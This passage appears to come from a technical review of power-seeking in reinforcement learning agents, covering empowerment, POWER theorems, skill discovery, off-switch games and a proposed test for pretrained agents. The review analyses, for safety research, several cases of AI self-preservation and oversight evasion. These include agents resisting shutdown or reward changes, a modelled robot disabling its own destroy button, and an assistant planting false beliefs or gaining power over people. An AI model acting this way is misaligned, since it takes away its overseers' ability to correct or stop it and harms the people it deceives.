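Realised influence is the information that flows from the person's actual actions to later states. Goal revelation cannot exceed it because the goal affects the world only through those actions. Empowerment is at least as large as realised influence because it is the maximum of this information flow over all ways of acting, including the person's own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model, did the derivations, but the steps are short and rest on standard theorems, so they are easy to check.

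We apply the chain to the reliable and broad positions by treating the four outcomes as goals. We assume that an agent in the reliable position heads for the first outcome whenever its goal is out of reach. If an agent always acts the same way for a given goal, its realised influence equals its goal revelation.

| | Reliable position | Broad position |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal success | 0.50 | 0.55 |
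| Floor (bits) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The floor rises with goal success, so it is higher in the broad position, while goal revelation and empowerment are higher in the reliable one. The positions also lose information about the goal for different reasons. In the reliable position, three goals lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing. In the broad position, each goal has its own behaviour, but chance makes the results harder to tell apart, which they call ambiguity. They prove that aliasing and ambiguity account for all the uncertainty about the goal that remains after observing the trajectory.

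They also derive a lower bound for goals that overlap. Calculating it requires only two statistics from interaction logs, the rate at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing and the average number of goals that a trajectory satisfies. They recommend using the bound to monitor a system but warn against training on it, because a system rewarded on this measurement corrupts it.

### Influence without goals, and goals without success

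None of the bounds holds in reverse, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a counterexample for each. In one, a person has three steps and starts in a hub with a board of seven on–off switches and doors to four rooms, each of which is a possible goal. The robot can either make the switches work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

With the board working, the person can flip any of seven switches or wait at each step, so there are 8³ possible trajectories and empowerment is 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the board, leaving the person unable to reach any room. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

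The example depends on D, under which only the rooms have value, and involves no noise. The person can reach 63 new states in three steps with the board but only 4 with the doors, so if every combination of room and switch settings were equally likely to be the goal, average optimal value would also favour the board. In a deterministic environment, maximizing empowerment amounts to assuming that every distinguishable outcome might matter.

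In the other example, a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure for either goal. If someone swaps the controls and the person keeps using them as before, the person never gets what they want. Their capability falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out the goal from the outcome.

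Average optimal value does not change either, because the best policy for each goal is to use the other control. The swap affects how much the person attains, but not how much they could attain from their position. Such a swap is a serious fault in an assistant, and neither goal revelation nor POWER would detect it.

### Agreement in random environments

The board and the swapped controls are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations without either problem. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, an agent chose once among eight actions, and each action could lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the agent always took the action most likely to reach its goal.

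The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, ambiguity accounted for 1.69 and aliasing for 0.14.

These simulations use ζ = 1 and no discounting, so the floor ranks states in the same order as average goal success. The rank correlation between the floor and empowerment therefore shows how closely empowerment agrees with average optimal value under uniform goals. It was 0.581, so the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment and goal revelation had a correlation of 0.751 and ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the floor had a correlation of 0.619 and ranked the same state highest in 41.8%.

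Goal revelation and the floor often narrowly disagreed about the best state. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The correlation between the two measures fell as environments grew, from 0.693 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.556 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Empowerment is a fair substitute for average goal success in these small environments, but there is no reason to expect it to do as well where most of what an agent can affect is irrelevant to its tasks.

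### A bound on average reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, offer a more direct link between empowerment and reward. Their assistant maximizes effective empowerment, E. This is a discounted sum, over steps, of the mutual information between the person's current action and a randomly timed future state. They compute it from the way the person and the assistant actually behave, without searching for the most informative way to act. If J is the person's return averaged over possible reward functions, their theorem states that, for γ close enough to 1,

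√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e ≈ 2.718 and β measures how closely the person's choices follow their reward. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and a very large β means almost perfect choices.

The theorem assumes a symmetric D. For n states, one draws n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, with all such lists equally likely, then multiplies each number by 1 − γ and subtracts 1/n. The printed formula can't be right, because once 1 − γ is below 1/n, every reward is negative, so J is negative and cannot be larger than a square root. Myers and colleagues probably meant to subtract (1 − γ)/n, which would centre the rewards on zero.

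The claim that the bound holds for any β above 0 also fails in the small environment. The right-hand side approaches 0 as β does, but E stays well above 0 however close γ is to 1, because a person who chooses at random between A, B and C still affects where they end up. Myers and colleagues do assume ergodicity, which they explain as being able to reach any state given unlimited time, but a person in the start state can do that.

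If ergodicity means instead that the person can always get from any state to any other, the small environment doesn't qualify, because nobody leaves A. In environments that do qualify, a single action makes less and less difference to where the person is in the distant future. As γ approaches 1, E therefore shrinks towards 0, and the reward that the bound guarantees shrinks with it. The theorem thus gives little support for using empowerment in place of average optimal value. It also sets only a minimum on reward, so a person may earn a high reward with very little effective empowerment. Someone with a known goal who always takes the best action has none, because their action is already certain and carries no information.

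The experiments in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, are better evidence. The assistant worked with a simulated person in three kitchens. In the most cramped one, the pair scored 91 with the empowerment assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the person's reward. The empowerment assistant also did best in the other two kitchens, with 72 against 60 for reward inference in one and 8.4 against 6.0 in the other. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people, and they note that it could do harm by discouraging a family from having a child, because a child would leave them fewer choices of holiday.

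### The rewards behind skill discovery

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyse skill-discovery methods that maximize the mutual information between a skill's label z and the states the agent visits. We can write this as

I(z; state) = average of [log₂ P(z | state) − log₂ P(z)]

The bracketed expression serves as the skill's reward. As in VISR, it is high in states that make the label easy to identify, so each policy learns to visit states that the other skills do not.

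The objective now looks much like average optimal value. We draw a reward by drawing a label, follow the policy trained for that reward, and average the results. But these rewards depend on the agent's own skills, so if one skill changes the states it visits, the rewards for all the others change. With average optimal value, the designer fixes D first, and the agent cannot alter it.

In the broad position, an agent would learn one skill for each outcome. A skill gets a reward of log₂(0.55/0.25) = 1.14 when it hits its target and log₂(0.15/0.25) = −0.74 when it misses, for an average of 0.29. In the reliable position, the agent would learn two skills, and each gets a reward of 1 every time. Under a fixed distribution of goals, a miss gets no reward and a hit gets the same reward in either position, so average optimal value is higher in the broad position.

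If the agent also chooses how often to use each skill, and we look only at the state after a fixed number of steps, the maximum mutual information is empowerment with whole policies as the inputs. Skill discovery then differs from average optimal value in the same ways empowerment does. VISR is a partial exception, because its loss nearly matches average return when D is fixed as white noise.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that swapping labels is harmless in ordinary skill discovery, since the agent assigned the labels and can look up which skill does what. It becomes a problem only if the labels stand for another person's goals. They also describe variants that couple the label to the final state or to the next state. The METRA method does not use mutual information, because its developers found that mutual information did not match useful variety in behaviour.

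### Optimal policies that skill discovery leaves out

Eysenbach and colleagues represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of discounted time it spends in each state. The achievable points fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and every reward function has an optimal policy at some corner. Maximizing mutual information puts skills only at corners. Each corner is optimal for some reward function, so every learned skill is the best policy for some task.

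Skill discovery doesn't put a skill at every corner. All the learned skills must be equally far from their average, and no achievable policy can be farther away. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. Unless the corners line up in a special way, this allows at most as many distinct skills as there are states. With n states and a actions there can be up to aⁿ corners, so the skills may miss almost all the optimal policies.

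Even three policies can show the gap. Suppose a very farsighted agent can end up in one of three places, with these probabilities:

| Policy | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Middle is the best policy if only the third place has a reward. But mutual information is highest, at 0.45 bits, when the agent uses Left and Right half the time each and never uses Middle. Left and Right are each 0.45 bits from their average, and Middle is 0.06 bits from it. If each place is equally likely to be the goal, an agent with all three policies succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 57% for an agent with only the two learned skills.

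Adding more skills would not help, since the agent would only learn copies of Left and Right. Eysenbach and colleagues report that adding actions to the mutual information also fails to find every optimal policy, as does training one policy for each goal state.

### A worst-case guarantee for adaptation

The skills are nevertheless the best preparation in a different sense. Suppose the agent will adapt to its task from some starting behaviour, described by the share of time it spends in each state. Its loss is its regret (the reward it fails to earn compared with the best policy) plus the KL divergence between its new behaviour and its starting behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average of the learned skills is the starting behaviour with the lowest worst-case loss, and that this loss equals the maximum mutual information.

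If an opponent picks the reward function, it can make rewards so high that the agent can't accept any regret and must adopt the optimal policy completely. The worst case is then the corner farthest from the starting behaviour, so the agent should start at the centre. In the example, the centre is the average of Left and Right, and adapting from there to any task takes at most about 0.45 bits.

Averaging over a fixed D leads to a different starting behaviour. Suppose nine tasks in ten reward only the first place, the others reward only the second, and all the rewards are large. Starting with 90% Left and 10% Right gives the lowest average cost, 0.18 bits compared with 0.45 from the centre, but it raises the cost of the rare task to 1.50 bits. Which starting behaviour is better depends on whether the designer trusts the probabilities in D.

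The guarantee also assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, as if it already knew how to produce any achievable pattern of visits. In practice, an agent learns by adjusting the parameters of a policy and has to discover what those changes do. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic".

Even with ideal adaptation, the result does not show which position an agent should seek, because it measures regret against the best policy available from the agent's own starting point. A very farsighted agent in A has nothing to adapt, so its worst-case adaptation penalty is 0. In C the penalty is 1.585 bits, equal to C's empowerment. An agent that chose where to wait by minimizing this penalty would enter A and be switched off, whereas one that maximized mutual information would enter C.

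## Tracing how reward-free pretraining could lead to power-seeking

An agent may enter C to keep its choices open until a task arrives, because it already has a task whose best outcome lies beyond C, or because it earns a reward just for having options. Reward-free pretraining can produce all three behaviours, but under different conditions, so a safeguard against one may have no effect on the others.

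### Waiting for a task

An agent trained to be ready for later instructions can learn to wait where it has the most POWER. For this to happen, its state must persist until the task begins, and the reward must arrive while the agent still has choices to make. The waiting policy must also be trained on the later return, and differences in mean reward must be too small to draw the agent elsewhere.

A household robot that handles requests over several months could meet these conditions. Nobody resets the house between requests, and the robot does better on the next request if it has charged its battery and stayed near its tools. Both actions are power-seeking in Turner's sense, and the robot's owner would probably welcome them. But the same training could teach the robot to keep tools that other people need, or to avoid the cupboard where its owner stores it.

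Resetting the agent before each task removes this incentive, as does giving it the reward at the first step. Most current zero-shot agents train under both conditions.

### Learning a policy for every reward

Power-seeking can also come from the tasks themselves. An agent prepared for every reward has learned the best policy for each one, as nearly as its training allows. If most of these policies keep options open, the agent will usually do so once it has a task, even if it is always reset to the start state first.

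In the small environment, with independent, identically distributed rewards and γ near 1, the best first move is A for 1/6 of reward functions, B for 1/3 and C for 1/2. The best first move therefore avoids A, the switched-off state, for five in six reward functions. This result depends on the agent being farsighted. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, and each first move is best for a third of reward functions.

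*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves a more general result for γ = 1, where an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. The theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one end state or going round a loop forever. It has two conditions:

1. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, after swapping some states in pairs.
2. Neither set shares any states with the other behaviours that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

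For most reward distributions, in the orbit sense, the larger set is then at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal behaviour.

In the small environment, staying in A is one long-run behaviour, and the other end states offer five more. If A has the highest reward of the six, swapping its reward with that of any other end state makes that other state the best, so every reward function that favours A has five counterparts that don't. The theorem also puts C, with three end states, ahead of B, with two.

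The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, so it doesn't show that the agent avoids passing through a state. A robot that seldom stops in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so if it rarely ends up in one, it must rarely enter one. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's usual score.

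An agent trained from scratch on a single reward function would make the same first move if it learned that function perfectly, so pretraining does not create this tendency. Pretraining gives one agent all of these policies, ready to use as soon as it has a task. This kind of power-seeking requires well-learned policies, a farsighted agent and an environment where shutting down cuts off more outcomes than staying active does. It does not require a persistent state or a waiting period.

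### Rewarding empowerment directly

Some pretraining methods reward the agent for having options. If the reward in each state is the agent's one-step empowerment there, the agent gets 0 bits in A, 1 in B and 1.585 in C, so it learns to enter C. It does this with or without resets, and whether or not it will ever be given a task.

Whether the behaviour continues during the task depends on what the designer keeps from pretraining. If the designer keeps only the agent's model of the environment and computes a new policy for the task, the preference for C disappears. The preference can persist if the designer starts from the pretrained policy and changes it only slightly, or keeps giving the agent the empowerment reward alongside the task reward.

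A continuing empowerment reward can stop the agent from doing its task. Suppose the agent in the small environment can also wait in C, where it receives no task reward. From C it can now reach four states in one step (C and the three end states), which gives it 2 bits of empowerment, while each end state gives it none. If the agent receives λ for each bit, it gets 2λ per step by waiting and at most 1 per step in an end state. When λ is above 1/2, the agent never leaves C, whatever its task. An agent that waits in C only because it doesn't know its task yet would leave as soon as it learned the task.

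### Why a share of reward functions is not a probability

Five reward functions in six lead away from A, but this share equals a deployed agent's probability of avoiding shutdown only if the agent's tasks really have independent, identically distributed rewards. If every task adds a bonus of 1/3 to A's reward, A becomes the best choice for about half of tasks instead of a sixth. A designer who wants an agent to shut down when it has no useful work could easily add such a bonus. Thorstad's objection to designer neutrality applies here, since counting reward functions leaves out the choices that designers will actually make.

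Users choose the tasks for an agent that has learned a policy for every reward. If a user asks a well-trained agent to enter A, it enters A and shuts down, because that is the best policy for that reward. The agent has no general aversion to shutting down. If nine in ten requests asked it to enter A, it would shut down nine times in ten, even though most of the policies it has learned lead elsewhere.

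Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that this thesis often doesn't help us predict behaviour, because we can't rank the agent's options by any relevant notion of power. One option might offer more money and another more allies. According to the paper, the thesis should be more predictive if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Those are also the cases where we would most want a reliable prediction and where we have the least experience of how agents behave.

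### When the agent can influence the announcement

The delayed-specification game assumes that an agent's actions cannot affect when it learns its reward, but in many real situations they can. An agent might move somewhere its designer can easily reach it, or it might go out of range or block the message that specifies its reward.

We can adapt the game's central theorem to cover this. Suppose every state has the same mean reward c, and the agent's path may affect the announcement time t, but the reward function may not affect it in any other way. The agent still learns nothing about its reward before the announcement, so the proof works as before. Its normalized return is

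c + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · (POWER(sₜ) − c)]

where the second term is 0 if the announcement never comes. With a constant mean reward, POWER is never below c, because an agent that knows its reward can always do at least as well as one that doesn't. Hearing the reward earlier is therefore never worse, provided the agent has the same POWER when it hears.

This gives an uncertain agent a reason to stay reachable. Suppose a very farsighted agent can wait either in C, where the announcement is certain to arrive in time, or in a remote place with ten end states, where the announcement arrives in time with probability q. Rewards are independent and uniform. The agent averages 3/4 per step in C. In the remote place, it averages 10/11 if it learns its reward in time and 1/2 if it doesn't. It should choose the remote place only if q is above about 0.61, even though POWER is higher there for every value of q.

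Once the agent knows its reward, the incentive can reverse. Suppose an agent in C learns that its end states are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If it waits, its designer may replace the reward function with a new one, drawn independently, and the agent will then go to whichever end state is best under the new function. That end state is worth only 0.5 on average under the old function, so the agent would lose an average of 0.4 per step by the old measure. An agent that maximizes only its current reward function should commit to the 0.9 end state at once, or prevent the designer from changing the function.

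In their paper on the game, Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares an environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep optimizing its current objective. They also note that the agent may travel so far that people can no longer easily reach it. Maximizing the agent's own POWER may therefore be a bad idea, even if it solves the game as defined.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) shows how uncertainty can preserve a robot's incentive to accept correction. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason not to act without permission, for example by disabling its off switch, as long as the human is at least somewhat rational.

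The surer the robot is that its action is good, the more rational the human must be for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 to the human with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting without permission is worth 2p − 1 on average, while waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e, which simplifies to p − e. Waiting is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 90% sure its action is good should let the human decide only if the human errs less than 10% of the time.

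*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the robot in this game always aims to benefit the human, so the human's decision about whether to switch it off gives it information about its own objective. If the robot instead treats a stated reward function as final, a later attempt to switch it off gives it no new information about its objective.

Zero-shot agents usually treat the reward function they receive as final. During training, each policy pursues one task vector z, and its value is estimated as if z will never change. Training does not reward the policy for resisting a change that never occurs in the training environment. But if that environment includes people who can interrupt the task, and actions that can stop them, the best policy for most rewards may well prevent the interruption. A designer could instead train the agent to treat each instruction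 as evidence about what the user wants, and to allow for further instructions.

### Do the theorems describe trained networks?

So far, the argument about learning a policy for every reward has assumed optimal policies, but trained networks rarely learn them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cautions that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the environment's full state, and that the paper's theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

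Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) raises a deeper objection. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) summarize it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, writing that reward affects how a network generalizes through the training updates it causes, but need not produce a network that tries to get reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, a reward for reaching a door might produce a habit of turning left. The theorems would then show which behaviour is optimal for the reward, but not what the network has learned. The reservation Turner added to his power-seeking essay in May 2023 rests on a similar worry.

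This objection is weaker for a zero-shot agent than for an ordinary reinforcement learner, because a zero-shot agent receives a summary of its reward function with each task. Reward is therefore an input to the finished system as well as a source of updates during training. The objection still matters in unfamiliar situations or tasks, where the agent may have learned a poor policy for the summary.

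### Systems that can aim at many outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli themselves respond by dropping the assumption of optimality. They consider any process that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting the parameter's entries reliably switches its choice from the first set to the second. If n different permutations do this, and always produce different parameters, then at least n times as many parameters in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first.

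For example, Pac-Man might face a choice between dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose dying has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. An agent that maximizes utility would die, but swapping the utility of dying with that of either fruit makes it stay alive. The same counting argument works for much cruder processes that don't maximize anything. Suppose an agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes its choice. An agent that always dies, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

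Whether a retargetable training process tends to produce power-seeking depends on the kind of outcomes it can be retargeted between. Turner and Tadepalli consider the video game Montezuma's Revenge and imagine that the player dies unless their first move is down a ladder. If we can retarget training only between immediate actions, most parameters lead to one of the four other moves, and the player dies. But if we can retarget it between long-run outcomes, most parameters lead to going down the ladder.

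In the game, a learning algorithm's ability also affects whether changing the rewards can change its behavior. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the item rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could collect either a key in the first room or a sword further away. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced training could therefore tend to produce power-seeking agents in the real world.

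Pretraining an agent for any reward aims at this kind of flexibility. In the small environment, suppose a farsighted agent has learned how to reach A, the shutdown state, and m of the other five end states, and goes to the best one it knows how to reach. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it shuts down for 1/(m + 1) of reward functions. That is half of them when m = 1, but only a sixth once it has learned to reach all five. Better preparation makes the agent more useful, but also means it shuts down on fewer tasks.

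The retargetability result doesn't require an optimal agent, but changing the parameter must change which outcomes the agent brings about, and the permuted parameters must be among those considered. The result still counts parameters without showing which ones people will choose. Turner and Tadepalli say it gives no cause for concern if the system shares human interests, and may not apply if the system's decisions are retargetable only over actions or not at all.

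### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the theorems with what an agent learns in training. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function, that may differ from the training reward. The possible goals are all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

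In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Carrying on never leads back to a state it visited in training, so we can permute the rewards of the unseen states without affecting how well the goal fits the training data. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. When γ is high enough, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of every repeatable state. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any repeatable state then makes carrying on the best choice. With n suitable repeatable states, at least n times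 as many goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, which Krakovna and Kramar express as a share of n/(n + 1).

If an agent met the small environment as a new situation of this kind, with A giving its reward only once, it could repeat only the other five end states. Each has a total discounted weight of γ/(1 − γ), which is γ times that of a state the agent enters immediately and never leaves. The condition on γ is that this weight exceeds 1, which is true for any γ above 1/2. Avoiding A is then better for at least five sixths of goals.

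The result depends on several strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list openly:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards are never negative.
- The agent is farsighted.
- It can't reach any training state from the new situation.

The random choice of goal is the hardest to accept. It treats a goal that assigns unrelated rewards to unseen states as no less likely than a simple one such as "reach the end". Networks do generalize from training, as the CoinRun agent did, so their rewards in new states are unlikely to be arbitrary. (The set also has no uniform distribution in the ordinary sense, because we can multiply any goal in it by an arbitrarily large number. The result needs only that permuted versions of a goal be equally likely.)

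Broad pretraining also makes the last assumption less plausible. An agent that has visited many states is less likely to meet a situation from which it can reach none of them. A zero-shot agent also doesn't have to learn one fixed goal, because it receives a goal with each task. Krakovna and Kramar's result is more relevant to agents that developers later train on particular tasks, since those agents might keep an unintended goal when they reach new states.

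### Whose power increases

POWER measures what one agent can achieve, and a gain for that agent need not harm anyone else. For example, a robot that charges its battery takes nothing important from its owner. To judge the danger, we also need to know how the agent's gain affects other people's options.

Some experiments have extended POWER to small grids shared by a human and a dominant AI agent. On average, the two agents competed over the positions they valued, even when their final goals did not conflict. Single-agent experiments suggest one reason. In a maze, a shortsighted agent (γ = 0.01) had high POWER at junctions throughout the maze, whereas a farsighted agent (γ = 0.99) had high POWER only in a few central cells. Farsighted agents with unrelated goals may therefore value the same few positions. We don't know how far these findings apply beyond small simulated grids.

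A simple case shows how this competition can arise. Suppose an agent and a person both reach C, each end state has room for only one of them, and their rewards are independent and uniform. Alone, either would average 3/4. If the agent chooses first, it still averages 3/4, but the person has only two end states left and averages 2/3, even though the agent has no wish to harm them. If the two had the same rewards, the person would average only 1/2, because the agent would take the best end state and leave the second best. An agent that wants the same things as a person can therefore still compete with them, unless it wants the person to have those things.

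*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* reports that there is no formal understanding yet of when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. But it cites experiments in which an agent that minimized a human's empowerment behaved adversarially, and others in which an agent that maximized it behaved helpfully. These results suggest giving an assistant the aim of increasing human power instead of its own.

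### An assistant that maximizes human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such an assistant. The assistant considers many goals people might have, predicts how they would pursue each one, and acts to make those goals easier to reach, without trying to learn what people currently want. In a small simulation with no task reward, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way.

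Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a version of the objective from a list of desirable properties. Individual power I is the logarithm of a sum over goals, measured in bits. The assistant combines the individual powers of everyone it affects into

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξI)

where ξ > 0 controls how strongly it protects the least powerful. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, the equivalent of one free choice between two outcomes. With ξ = 1, aggregate power is −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If one person loses their choice, their term rises from 1/2 to 1, and aggregate power is negative however much the other person gains. The assistant then aims to increase this quantity over time, but deliberately does not maximize it completely, because the measure may leave out something important.

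The measure also accounts for human mistakes. An assistant that maximized a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but too many options can make it harder to pick the right one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ how strongly the assistant favours reliable success. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the assistant would offer about six.

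An assistant that cares about human power may still act to preserve itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings of their model, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use either button or its help is too valuable. Suppose the robot's help lets a person reach eight equally reliable goals instead of two. Destroying the robot would reduce that person's power by 2 bits at every later step, while the option to destroy it adds at most 1 bit.

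Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, so, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't treat a button press as evidence that it should stop. They suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people have and gives those goals more weight. This could restore some of the incentive to accept shutdown, though they have not shown that it would.

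The assistant might also gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it could do research for someone and share results that only it understands well enough to use. In some situations, it could also raise its measure of human power by giving people false beliefs about one another. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are always undesirable, since the assistant would produce them only when they increased human power by its own measure. That condition offers little protection if the measure is wrong, or if the assistant's model of people is too favourable to its own plans. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail, and for tests with real people in large environments where mistakes would matter.

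## Testing a pretrained agent for power-seeking

Three kinds of agent may avoid the switched-off state A: one that is waiting for a task, one that has learned a policy for every reward, and one that earns a reward for having options. They respond differently when we reset them before each task or change the reward distribution D, so an experiment can tell them apart.

### A test procedure

1. Fix D, the discount factor and the revelation time before training, so that nobody can choose D afterwards to fit the agent's behaviour.
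2. Sample reward functions from D, find the best policy for each one from every state of interest, and average the results. This estimates average optimal value, from which we can calculate POWER.
3. Pretrain the agent and record which state it occupies when the task arrives.
4. Record the same for an agent that acts at random, and for agents that each trained on a single reward function from D.
5. Train and test again, this time resetting the agent to the start state before every task.
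6. Repeat with a D that favours the switched-off state.

The table shows how often each kind of agent should be in A, B or C in the small environment if rewards are independent and uniform, the agents are very farsighted, and the task arrives after one step.

| Agent | A | B | C | Average POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.639 |
| Trained on one task from D | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.681 |
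| Spreads its time evenly | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.681 |
| Trained to wait for a task | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 |

The reward is known when an agent is trained on one task, and half of these agents go to C only because their best end state lies beyond it. Their average POWER is therefore higher than a random agent's. A pretrained agent's POWER has to exceed that average before its position suggests that it is keeping options open for an unknown task.

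Each trained agent counts as one observation, however many episodes it runs, because an agent with a fixed first move repeats it every time. If training left agents with no preference among A, B and C, the chance that five separately trained agents would all enter C is 1 in 243.

### What each explanation predicts

For the last step of the procedure, we can add 1/3 to A's reward in every task, which raises A's POWER to 5/6, above C's 3/4. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that the test needs such a change because models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, and only a very particular reward function makes such a state the best choice.

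An agent waiting for a task should enter C if nobody resets it, and A once A's reward is higher. If it trained with a reset before every task, it has no reason to prefer any of the three. We need all of these results together because an agent might enter C for many other reasons.

An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment should enter C in every version of the test, because its reward doesn't depend on resets or D. If an agent supposedly trained for readiness enters C when A has the most POWER, it probably either is responding to something other than D or has not learned D well.

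Power-seeking that comes from the tasks appears only after the agent has a task. To test for it, we tell the agent its reward in the start state and record its first move. A well-trained agent should avoid A on five tasks in six, or on about half of tasks once A's reward is higher, and resets during pretraining should make no difference. Agents trained from scratch on the same tasks should behave the same way. If the pretrained agent shuts down clearly less often than those agents on tasks where A is best, pretraining has probably added a preference that doesn't come from the tasks.

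### Weak solvers and badly chosen distributions

The program that solves the sampled tasks may not find the best policies. Suppose it finds the best of C's end states only a fraction f of the time and otherwise picks one at random, but always finds the better of B's two. It will estimate C's POWER as 1/2 + f/4, which is below B's 2/3 if f is less than 2/3. An agent that entered C would then appear to give up power.

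In a small environment, we can calculate the POWER of each state with an exact solver. In a larger one, we can give a solver more computing time until the ranking of states stops changing. We should not use the pretrained agent as the solver, because it will probably do best from states where it has practised, which would make the place where it usually waits look powerful. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also defines a version of POWER that allows for imperfect policies. This version measures what a particular agent could achieve, which is worth reporting separately.

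Sampling too few reward functions can also reverse the ranking. The POWER of B and C differs by 1/12, and the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.31/√N for N reward functions. The estimate would put B above C about one time in nine with 20 reward functions, and almost never with 1,000.

A badly chosen distribution D can hide power-seeking. If the goals come from the records of a program that explores at random, A, B and C have equal POWER, so an agent that always enters C scores no higher than a random agent. If C's end states always share one reward, that agent scores lower than a random agent. It is therefore sensible to choose several distributions in advance, including one with independent rewards, and report the results for all of them.

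### Two gridworlds with a delayed task

The closest existing experiment is by Turner and colleagues, who used the delayed-specification game to score agents in two small gridworlds. In Options, which comes from Turner's earlier work, the agent can push a crate into a corner. In Damage, the agent may bump into a person who paces back and forth. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions or do nothing.

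The test compared two agents with the same goal. The ordinary agent follows the best policy for reaching it. The other also receives the penalty from attainable utility preservation (AUP), calculated here from 20 random reward functions and a comparison with doing nothing.

At step 10, each agent learns a new reward function, which it has not seen before, and follows the best policy for it from then on. Its score under the new reward function is

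discounted reward while waiting + γ¹⁰ · V*(s₁₀)

This is the return, before averaging over D or rescaling, that the game's central theorem divides into mean reward and POWER. Since γ is 0.996, the first ten steps carry only about 4% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on how well the agent could do from its position at step 10.

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions with independent uniform rewards. They also tested a "true" reward function and its inverse. The true function gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect (pushing the crate into the corner or bumping into the person). The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

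| | Options | Damage |
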